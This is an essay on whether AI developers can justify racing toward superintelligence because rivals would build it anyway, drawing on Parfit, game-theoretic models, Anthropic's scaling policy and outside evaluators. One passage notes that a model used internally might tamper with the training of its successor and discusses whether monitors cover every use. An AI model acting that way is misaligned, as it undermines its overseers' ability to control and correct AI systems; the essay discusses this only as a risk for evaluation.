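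Researchers disagree about which game describes the competition between the United States and China. Supporters of racing assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The paper rejects this assumption, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the danger of war and of losing control of the technology makes the competition a trust dilemma.

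Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think that what states do depends on how bad each believes a catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning safely. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are nearly tied. At levels of fear in between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

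Whether a leader is right to claim that its rival would race regardless therefore depends on what the rival fears. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing as people take the danger more seriously. However, their model assigns the same 15 percent risk to racing by either state, so it leaves out A's and B's belief that each is the safer builder. States that believe this may find it harder to stop than the model suggests.

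### Two people who kill the same victim

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined a simpler case in which two people can each say that the other would have done it. In Parfit (1984), *Reasons and Persons*, X and Y shoot a victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so if we judge each shot only by the difference it made, neither X nor Y did anything wrong. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

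Two developers who rely on the no-difference version are in the position of X and Y. Each says the other would have killed everyone anyway. If that were a good defense, they could wipe out humanity without either acting wrongly.

Parfit also limits the set to the smallest group of people who could have spared the victim by all acting differently. The victim would have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers, because X and Y could have spared the victim without him.

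Parfit doesn't require an agreement between people who cause harm together, so his argument can apply to rival developers even though they have no common plan and would like to see each other go bankrupt. He doesn't say that X and Y had a plan. In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes the pain of each of a thousand victims worse by an amount too small to notice. When all of them have pressed, the victims are in severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer acts wrongly if he knows what the presses do together and believes that enough others will press.

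We can test this by imagining that the torturers have never met. Each presses his button at home, having read in the newspaper that 999 strangers do the same every morning. This hardly seems better than pressing it in a shared office. AI developers know far more about each other than these strangers do. They defend building dangerous AI on the grounds that they expect others to build it, but for Parfit, expecting others to do the same is part of what makes each torturer's act wrong.

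If X did not know about Y, we could condemn him without Parfit's argument, because he would have expected his shot to determine whether the victim died. People who believe in moral constraints don't need the argument either, since they can say that X shot an innocent man. It matters most to people who judge acts by their results, because without it they might have to excuse him.

It is less effective against the mitigation version. In another case, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life in a way that also kills the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. The victim is no worse off, another person lives, and X alone is responsible for the harm, because Y would not have killed the victim if X had not poisoned him.

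A careful developer would like its position to be like Y's. But X has already given the poison and nobody can take it back, whereas a rival developer can still stop. Y also kills only because of what X did, and a developer that would keep building after its rival stopped can't say that it builds only because of its rival. If the rival would also keep building after the developer stopped, both belong to the harmful set, like the two people who fired at once.

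If instead A and B would each stop on seeing the other stop, either could prevent the catastrophe by stopping. Neither would be replaced, so the defense fails for both. They will behave this way if they care only about the risk and can see each other's choices.

A can accept Parfit's argument but deny that it applies here. The torturers' victims suffer most when every torturer presses the button, whereas A thinks people are safer with both developers building than with B building alone. That is a good answer if A is more careful than B. But B will give the same answer, and at most one of them can be the more careful developer.

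### Greater care as a principle

In the 2025 LessWrong thread that Samin started, a critic saw "no principle" that would allow Anthropic to build technology that could kill everyone while forbidding others to do so. The critic wanted no company to build it.

Another participant answered that someone at Anthropic might think the risk of doom is 15 percent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 percent if another company does. They might also doubt that they could get governments to stop everyone.

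This does supply a general principle: any developer may build if it is safer than whoever would build instead. We follow a similar principle when we let trained surgeons operate and forbid everyone else. So if the critic meant that any such distinction must be special pleading, the critic was wrong.

But surgeons don't license themselves. If each developer applies the principle using its own estimates, A and B both pass and the principle permits the race, though at most one would pass if somebody applied it using the true figures.

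Letting developers judge themselves becomes more dangerous as their number grows. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If each of ten developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe enough to build, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will make that mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

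The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic can't show that it is safer than its rivals unless the rivals also admit evaluators and accept the same tests. Even then, the evaluators would judge today's models and practices, while the principle concerns how each company would build superintelligence with a competitor close behind.

A company may also be safer than its rivals without being safe. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called most of Anthropic's employees "abhorrently reckless" about AI risk, but still believed more of them were thoughtful about it than at other leading companies.

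A regulator could compare companies and stop the more dangerous ones. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company that submits to such a regulator no longer judges its own carefulness. But Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a leading company that helps write the rules has an advantage in meeting them.

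The critics replied to the figures of 15 and 30 percent that Anthropic's rivals probably wouldn't drop out. They also said that anyone who believes these figures should say so and ask the American government to stop everyone in the world, themselves included. In the table for A and B, both developers agree that the best outcome is for nobody to build.

Amodei's proposal for a power to block dangerous deployments falls short of a ban on building superintelligence. A defender can answer that a worldwide ban may be unachievable. A therefore shouldn't rely on getting one, but this doesn't give A a reason to stop asking, because A loses nothing if B has to stop too.

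### Acting on the policy one wants for everyone

Carlsmith thinks that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. In a footnote to his announcement, he considered a subtler version of the symmetry argument. Some decision theorists think that when you make a choice, you should take account of others who reason the same way you do. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You can't cause your copy to cooperate, but it will make the same choice you do, so you can expect a better result if you cooperate. Applied to AI, this reasoning might imply that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, and stay out of the race.

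Carlsmith replied that some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions suggesting that they would go ahead regardless of what others did. They aren't similar to Anthropic in the relevant way, so its restraint would be no evidence about theirs. He mentioned a variant in which Anthropic would follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better views, but he found it less natural.

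His reply works against anyone who expects all the other companies to match one company's restraint, but it doesn't settle what companies that do reason alike should do. Suppose two developers think alike and a third will race regardless. The third's risk is 30 percent if it builds alone and 35 percent if it races. If the other two really have a 15 percent risk each and all three are equally likely to win, the total risk is about 22 percent if all three build and 30 percent if the two stop, so the two should carry on. But if they are no more careful than the third, the total is 35 percent if all three build and still 30 percent if the two stop, so they should stop together.

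Each developer can also use Carlsmith's reply against the others. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that races because it expects others to race regardless from one that would race whatever its rivals did. So when a company races, it gives its rivals evidence that they can't influence it.

Neel Nanda, who defended plans like Anthropic's in the LessWrong debate, was willing to hold the company to the related standard that it should act in ways that would make everyone much better off if others did the same. Whether building meets that standard depends on how we describe the policy. "Build if you believe you are the safest" fails because A and B would both build. "Build only while your rivals refuse to stop" does better because, if every developer followed it and could see that the others did too, they could all stop.

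### The same argument between states

Governments can also make the replacement defense about each other, and American governments do. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump answered that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei, who supported the slowdown, also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to America and the world.

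In China's reply, reported in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. He rejected the American argument and did not say in turn that China must build superintelligence because America would be careless with it.

A Chinese official could easily make the same argument, using American sources to present the United States as the less careful rival. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's earlier hope that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They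 think arguments like this give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China being in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute cited a plan by the head of Alibaba, a Chinese company, to spend over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. But one company's plan is not a national program, and China is short of the chips that such a program would need.

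Even if China is not racing now, the American argument could cause it to start. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed. The United States would then be in A's position, facing a rival that had confirmed American fears by racing, partly because of those fears.

Unlike A and B, two states can each be right that the other's victory would be worse for it, because each counts domination by the other as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence instead. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build it, since 10 percent is less than 20.

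People in Brazil or Indonesia might do the calculation differently. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. The risk of extinction is then 2 percent if America holds back and 10 percent if it builds. Building would lower the risk only if China's chance of losing control were above 50 percent. An American president may have special duties to Americans, but the replacement defense has to justify the danger to everyone who would bear it.

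Even someone with good reason to fear a rival's victory can consider extinction worse. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, recalled discussing the possibility that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

Neither government can easily check how careful the other would be, but each may find it easier to check whether the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which other states could see being built. They add that the checks need not be perfect if both sides would much rather stop than race, just as A should abstain once it sees more than a 25 percent chance that B will. Rendall and colleagues expect checking to become harder in the long run, as better algorithms let developers build superintelligence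 with widely available hardware.

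## What a developer who relies on the defense must then do

A developer that sincerely claims to make people safer by building dangerous AI has to keep that claim true, which gives it duties toward the people it endangers. Anthropic has put more of the argument in writing than its competitors, so it is the easiest company to assess against those duties.

### Staying safer than the alternative

In the worked example, the careful developer's system has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and the rival's has a 35 percent risk in a race. By joining, the developer made the rival hastier and made it certain that somebody would build the technology, so its own system has to be much safer than the rival's just to make up for those effects. A risk of 30 percent would be too high, even though the developer might still think of itself as the careful one.

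| Risk of the developer's own system | Total risk if it races | Total risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 27% |
| 19% | 27% | 27% |
| 25% | 30% | 27% |
| 35% | 35% | 27% |

At 25 percent risk, the developer is ten points safer than its rival but still puts everyone in more danger than if it had stayed out.

Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the costs are comparable. GovAI welcomed this promise, and it is a useful minimum, but a developer that only matches its rival is in the last row of the table. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing AI's risks. That comes closer to what the defense requires, although the company does not commit to it.

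How safe the developer must be also depends on how dangerous its rival is, and Anthropic has changed its account of which rivals would justify lower standards. As GovAI recounts, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" advancing so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help defend against. The second version covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has been to start from a lower level of protection and adopt stronger measures only if other developers do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

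In less than three years, the policy went from describing the rival as a villain to describing it as an ordinary competitor. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about competition than to keep a promise the company would break. That is fair, but an ordinary competitor gives a developer less justification for joining the race. If the rival's risk were 20 percent alone and 25 percent in a race, the careful developer's own risk would have to be below 11 percent, instead of below 19, for joining to make anyone safer.

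### Publishing the comparison

Outsiders can't assess a comparison they haven't seen. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In March, GovAI wrote that it knew of no other frontier company that gave structured explanations for its decisions to proceed.

Anthropic has to compare itself with its competitors in these reports only if it decides for itself that the risk from the whole industry is high and that its case for going ahead rests partly on the risks its competitors pose. Yet Amodei has relied on the comparison in public, saying that a company like Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. A company that uses this argument to win public trust should publish the reasoning behind it every time.

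Anthropic can also leave out of the required comparison how much its progress speeds up its rivals. In the worked example, that effect cancels more than half of the developer's contribution to safety.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. On paper, this is closer to what the defense requires than a promise to match competitors, because OpenAI has to remain more careful than the rival it cites. Anthropic, however, has promised to publish much more about its reasoning, and to do so on a regular schedule.

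### Letting outsiders check it

A company will usually judge its own carefulness generously, so outsiders need to see the evidence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began letting a team from METR work inside it in October 2026, with roughly the access an employee has. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, will make its risk assessments public. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

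Access of this kind matters because evaluators used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A model can cause serious harm while the company is using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators can't examine those by testing the finished product. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its reasons are good.

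In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic similarly excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with an employee from serving as an outside reviewer of its risk reports.

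METR's next reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a finding that an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish.

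But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a good reason for a company worried about a race to keep evidence secret, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and only people who have seen the evidence can tell whether it is the real one. When Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report on its most capable models, its policy requires a full outside review, and the reviewers may publicly criticize the redactions. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers.

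Gyges's point about authority still stands despite METR's candor, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it. There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Investing alongside the company it evaluates gives Accenture a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

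### Using the influence it gains

Christensen's argument about arms sales implies that a developer must do more than stay safer than its rival and prove it. Christensen argues that if selling weapons gave Britain influence over the Saudi military, the sales also increased Britain's capacity to rescue people, and Britain had to keep using that capacity until doing so required an unreasonable sacrifice. This is the ordinary duty to rescue, not a special duty of sellers, and it requires more of those who can do more. A developer that has achieved the "sufficient good" may therefore still have to do more.

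AI developers claim influence too, so the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the careful developer in the worked example could cut the rival's risk in the race from 35 percent to 30 by handing over its best safety methods, but would lose some customers. The total risk would fall from 25 percent to 22.5, which means 200 million fewer expected deaths. A developer that asks only whether joining beats abstaining has no reason to do this, since joining already beat abstaining at 25 percent. On Christensen's argument, it must hand the methods over unless that requires an unreasonable sacrifice, and losing some customers is plainly a reasonable one.

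Someone has to bear that cost. Christensen points out that arms companies may make a fortune while taxpayers pay for the military advisers who exercise the influence. At Anthropic, much of the cost would fall on shareholders, who since November have included members of the public. They could fairly object to bankruptcy, but not to every loss of revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. One rise in the share price proves little, but it weakens the excuse that investors would never tolerate a delay.

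Amodei writes that, to influence other companies, he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 people to safety work.

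Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to show that they would fit in. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He mainly objects that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, and he considers even its best precautions woefully inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's influence does both good and harm, and the company needs to show that the good outweighs the harm.

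Trying to persuade others can be worthwhile even if some will never listen. Christensen grants that some country will always be willing to arm the Saudis, but thinks persuading others to stop still helps, because fewer sellers mean higher prices and so fewer weapons. A country can also hold up its partners' sales. When Germany stopped exporting arms to Saudi Arabia, British politicians complained that a British company could not deliver its Typhoon fighter jets, which German firms help to make. Persuading one of several rival AI developers to slow down also achieves something, so a developer can't use the most reckless rival's refusal to listen as an excuse for not trying.

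### Supporting rules that would bind everyone

If competition is the reason a developer can't be safer, rules that apply to all its competitors would remove that reason. A developer that cites competition but does little to obtain such rules is relying on a problem it could help to solve. GovAI made this criticism of Anthropic after the company rewrote its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. GovAI replied that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should push harder for regulation, and that it seemed to be doing less than that reasoning required, although the politics were difficult.

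Anthropic's conduct on legislation was already in dispute. In 2024, California legislators proposed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for major changes, including removing the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. The legislature made many of them, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics accused Anthropic of weakening a bill it should have supported, while its defenders thought it had made the bill workable. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

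A developer that says competition forces it to take risks should find it hard to explain why it wanted to remove early enforcement, the provision most likely to restrain a reckless rival before a disaster. Anthropic could answer that badly drafted enforcement powers would burden careful companies without making them safer.

Amodei's recent proposals are stronger. In 2025, he opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI when no federal law existed to replace their rules. Ortutay reports that in November he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. He also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, and wants companies that comply with the new rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly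 agrees with both points.

These proposals count in Anthropic's favor, because a company looking for protection from competitors would not usually ask to remain liable. But they are less definite than its proposals about China, since Amodei backed three specific bills on China and gave only an early outline of rules for American companies. In October, the company was still planning a policy framework on the pace of development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to go public. A company in that position should expect people to judge its support for regulation by the laws it helps to pass.

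### When to stop

The defense no longer holds when people would be as safe without the developer. That could happen in several ways, and Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in only one of them, when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clearly has no competitor close behind.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of automated research. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. So the first half of the condition seems to be met.

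The second half is not met, and may never be. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so in other cases. For example, it has delayed its next model, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay shows that the company will slow down without being obliged to, but not when it would have to stop.

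A developer who relies on the defense should stop if its rival becomes just as careful, because racing against that rival then only adds to the danger. Amodei plans to improve the whole industry by example, but the better this plan works, the less reason Anthropic has to keep building. He could reply that rivals would drop their precautions if the leader left the race. That may be true, but by his own account a company can still set an example without being in the lead.

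Joining the race also makes the rival more dangerous, which tempts the developer to justify taking more risk itself. Suppose the developer leaves, but the rival stays as hasty as it became during the race, with a 35 percent risk and a 90 percent chance of finishing. The total risk is then 31.5 percent, and staying looks better than leaving as long as the developer's own risk is below 28 percent. Before it joined, the limit was 19 percent. The best protection is to set the limit before joining and let someone else decide whether the company has crossed it.

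Karnofsky opposes fixing such limits in advance. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took significant responsibility for the policy change and accepted that Anthropic was to blame for giving people the impression that it had committed to pausing. According to the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Under that approach, the company would decide whether to halt when the time came, based on the evidence it had then.

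GovAI reports a good argument against requiring a company to pause once its model reaches a certain level. Such a rule gives the company an incentive to deny that the model has reached that level. But a company without a rule has the same incentive to deny that the danger is serious, and its critics have no definite commitment to hold it to. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could decide whether a model had reached the level, which would remove much of the objection.

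Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is in one way stricter than the replacement defense, since it would apply even if a careless rival carried on. But he has not explained what would change his mind. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee with a favorable view of the company, thinks it might one day have to drop out of the race. If even he considers this possible, the company should be able to describe the circumstances that would require it.

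### What employees owe

An employee's choice differs from the company's because she can do useful work at a company that does harm. Carlsmith made this argument when he joined Anthropic, and the worked example supports it. Suppose the rival's risk in the race is 40 percent, so the developer raises the total risk from 27 percent to 27.5 by joining and should not have joined. A safety researcher who cuts the risk of the developer's system from 15 percent to 14.9 still lowers the total by 0.05 points, which prevents four million expected deaths.

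This works only if her research doesn't also help the company race. Safety methods can make a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell. If her work made the company successful enough to raise the rival's risk by a tenth of a point, that increase would cancel everything she had achieved. Colleagues who make the models more capable can't use Carlsmith's argument. Their work is what the company's own defense has to justify, so they have more reason to check whether it does.

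Employees are also well placed to do the checking. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them, lets staff report violations of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are valuable only if employees use them. An employee who learns from an unredacted report that the company is more dangerous than it admits can't excuse her silence by saying that someone else would have had her job.

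Employees can also resign, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. A resignation may not slow a company much, since it can hire somebody else, but outsiders can learn something from it that the company left out of its reports. The choice is harder for a safety researcher, whose replacement might be less willing to object. She has a reason to stay as long as she can still change what the company does, but that reason weakens each time the company overrules her.

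Owning shares in the company makes it harder to be impartial in all of these judgments. Presumably for this reason, Anthropic's criteria for outside evaluators rule out anyone who owns its equity. Its employees have the same difficulty when they estimate the company's risks, and Ortutay describes Amodei as a billionaire. Shares strengthen the reason to continue because, as in Tan's model of the race, an owner gains more than other people if things go well and loses the same as everyone else if they go badly. Owners have no extra reason for caution, since a catastrophe that made their shares worthless would also kill people who own none.

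The bias from owning shares remains even if defenders of employee shareholding are right that the money may do good and that people who have given years to a company deserve part of its success. An employee who helps decide whether a model is safe could sell her shares once she is allowed to, or commit to giving them away. If she keeps them, she should at least let someone without shares make the final judgment.

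### Signs of a pretext

A developer may sincerely believe the replacement defense and still fall short of some of these duties. The following signs, especially several at once, suggest that it would build whatever its rivals did:

- It boasts of being safer than its rivals but never asks whether people would be safer if it had stayed out (the duty to stay safer than the alternative).
- It cites its rivals' carelessness in speeches and essays, then leaves the comparison out of its risk reports or ignores its own effect on their speed (the duty to publish the comparison).
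- It withdraws access from evaluators who criticize it, or stops them from commenting on what it has redacted (the duty to let outsiders check).
- It keeps safety methods from its rivals in order to protect its sales (the duty to use its influence).
- It supports detailed laws to restrain its rivals but only general principles for restraining itself (the duty to support rules that bind everyone).
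- It finds a new reason to continue when its rivals become more careful, or moves its limits whenever it gets close to them (the duty to stop).
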